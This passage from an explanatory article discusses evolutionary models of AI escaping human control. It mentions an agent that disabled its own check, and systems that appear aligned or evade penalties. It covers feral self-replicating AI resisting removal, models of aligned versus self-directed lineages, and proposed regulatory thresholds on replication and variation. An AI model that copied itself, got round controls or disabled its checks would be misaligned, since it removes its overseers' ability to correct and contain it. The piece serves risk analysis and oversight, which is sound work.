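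If a feral population did establish itself, removing it could be hard. Müller and his co-authors compare imperfect containment with antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose each round of removal eliminates 99% of ordinary copies but only half of a resistant variant, and that both types otherwise multiply equally fast. Twice as many survivors as removals is not needed for the variant to win. It survives at 50 times the rate of the others, so each round multiplies its odds by 50. If it begins as one copy in a million, its odds after four rounds are

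50^4 / 999,999 = 6.25

and it makes up about 86% of the population, provided that chance has not eliminated it while it was rare.

Boudry agrees that feral AI would be very difficult to eradicate, and he thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually. He expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have adapted to each other for decades without either winning for good, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Docile AI systems could help hunt down the feral ones.

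The comparison with computer viruses is useful because it concerns real software and real defenders. The comparison with parasites is weaker because biologists can study only the hosts that survived, which makes existing parasite-host pairs a biased sample of all such pairs. In Tierra, hyperparasites drove the parasites to extinction. Boudry acknowledges that early humans exterminated many large animals, though he thinks feral AI would face stronger opposition because it would have to compete with domesticated AI.

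### What selection sustains without human control

People might also lose control gradually, as AI systems come to need less help. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay suggests that breeding would still protect us for a while, since feral dogs are friendlier to people than wolves are. Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model of human and AI populations to show when such friendliness would last.

The model divides AI into instances, each a fixed amount of computing power running a copy of an AI model. Instances with the same inherited policy form a lineage, and one cycle of training and deployment counts as a generation. An aligned instance spends a fraction *c* of its resources on serving people, while a self-directed instance spends everything on replicating itself. Aligned behaviour therefore slows a lineage's growth in normal times, and any general benefit to humanity helps rival lineages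 just as much.

Helping people can still pay as insurance. The instances of a lineage share parameters and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable them all. This happens with probability *p* in each generation, and people then restore some of the instances. They restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they direct their help. Let *a* be the lineage's capacity to restore itself, divided by the capacity that people provide. If people offer no other reward and *s* is above one half, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when the share of aligned behaviour is

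*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*) / (2*s* − 1)

or zero if this is negative, or one if it is greater than one.

Suppose a shared failure happens in 2% of generations and the service costs 10% of an instance's resources. The formula then gives the following results:

| Accuracy of human help (*s*) | Capacity for self-restoration (*a*) | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
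| 95% | 0.10 | 4% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0 |

A fully self-directed lineage would lose every instance at the first failure if people directed their help with perfect accuracy and the lineage could not restore itself. Making a fifth of its behaviour aligned reduces its growth in normal generations by 2% and saves it from extinction. But self-directed instances also get some help if people direct it less accurately, and a lineage that can restore itself needs less help. In this example, no aligned behaviour remains once the lineage's own capacity for restoration reaches about a fifth of what people provide.

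Lo and Zhao identify several ways the arrangement could break down. If a lineage can protect itself with fewer resources by restoring itself than by serving people, selection replaces the service entirely instead of keeping a mixture of the two. A growing AI population may also have to share a fixed amount of human help, so each instance gets less. And people may stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits whether or not they check.

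Direct control over copying can establish aligned behaviour, within limits. If testers make mistakes, weak penalties don't discourage self-directed behaviour, and very strong ones can favour systems that appear aligned or evade the penalty. Once the restrictions end, aligned behaviour gradually erodes unless people keep rewarding it with their help. This resembles functional decay in Avida. On this view, mutation and selection would eventually remove friendliness inherited from breeding unless it was tied to something that still helped AI systems spread.

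The model also gives some support to the idea that dependence protects people. If AI can't restore itself at all, it can't drive the human population to zero, because its own numbers collapse as human help disappears. If it can grow without people, the outcome may depend on luck. In 52% of 1,000 simulations that began from the same state and differed only in the timing of failures, aligned behaviour rose enough to secure human growth within ten human generations.

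That percentage is not a forecast, because Lo and Zhao chose the costs and probabilities instead of estimating them from real AI systems, and they assumed that self-directed AI harms people. The model still clarifies what domestication depends on. While people decide which systems to restore, they impose part of the fitness, and a system can benefit from serving them. As AI systems become able to restore and copy themselves, fitness becomes implicit and that benefit disappears, even if nobody selected them for selfishness.

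### Measuring how close a system is

The distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios is of little use to a regulator who can't tell which one a given system is in. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an assessment that looks for a working evolutionary loop in a system and everything connected to it. They list five properties to examine:

- whether it can replicate or start new instances on its own
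- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist and pass to later versions
- whether it has ways to vary, such as rewriting its code or merging with other models
- what selects among the variants, for example benchmarks, engagement, market performance or success in evading controls
- what it can reach, such as browsers, cloud computers, robots or an institution's procedures

As an example of why this is urgent, they cite an agent that can revise its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. Such an agent varies and persists, but that alone doesn't enable it to reproduce.

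Several of the five properties are already common. The Darwin Gödel Machine has variation, persistence and selection, but its software controls when an agent produces offspring, and the experiment took place in isolation. Independent replication and access to outside resources therefore distinguish an ecosystem from a breeding programme better than the other properties do. Simply counting the properties would miss this difference.

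Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records showing where each version's prompts, tools and other components came from. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive shows the value of such records, since it exposed the agent that had disabled its own check. These records would be much harder to maintain for open-weight models, because users can modify a copy without telling anyone.

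Some of the proposed limits are simple prohibitions. An agent should not acquire cloud computing on its own or deploy itself without supervision, and its operators should be able to revoke any variant. Rana and Singh don't give numerical thresholds for the other limits, such as how much variation or persistence is too much. A regulator could begin with the prohibitions, which directly address control over reproduction, while researchers work out how to measure the other properties.
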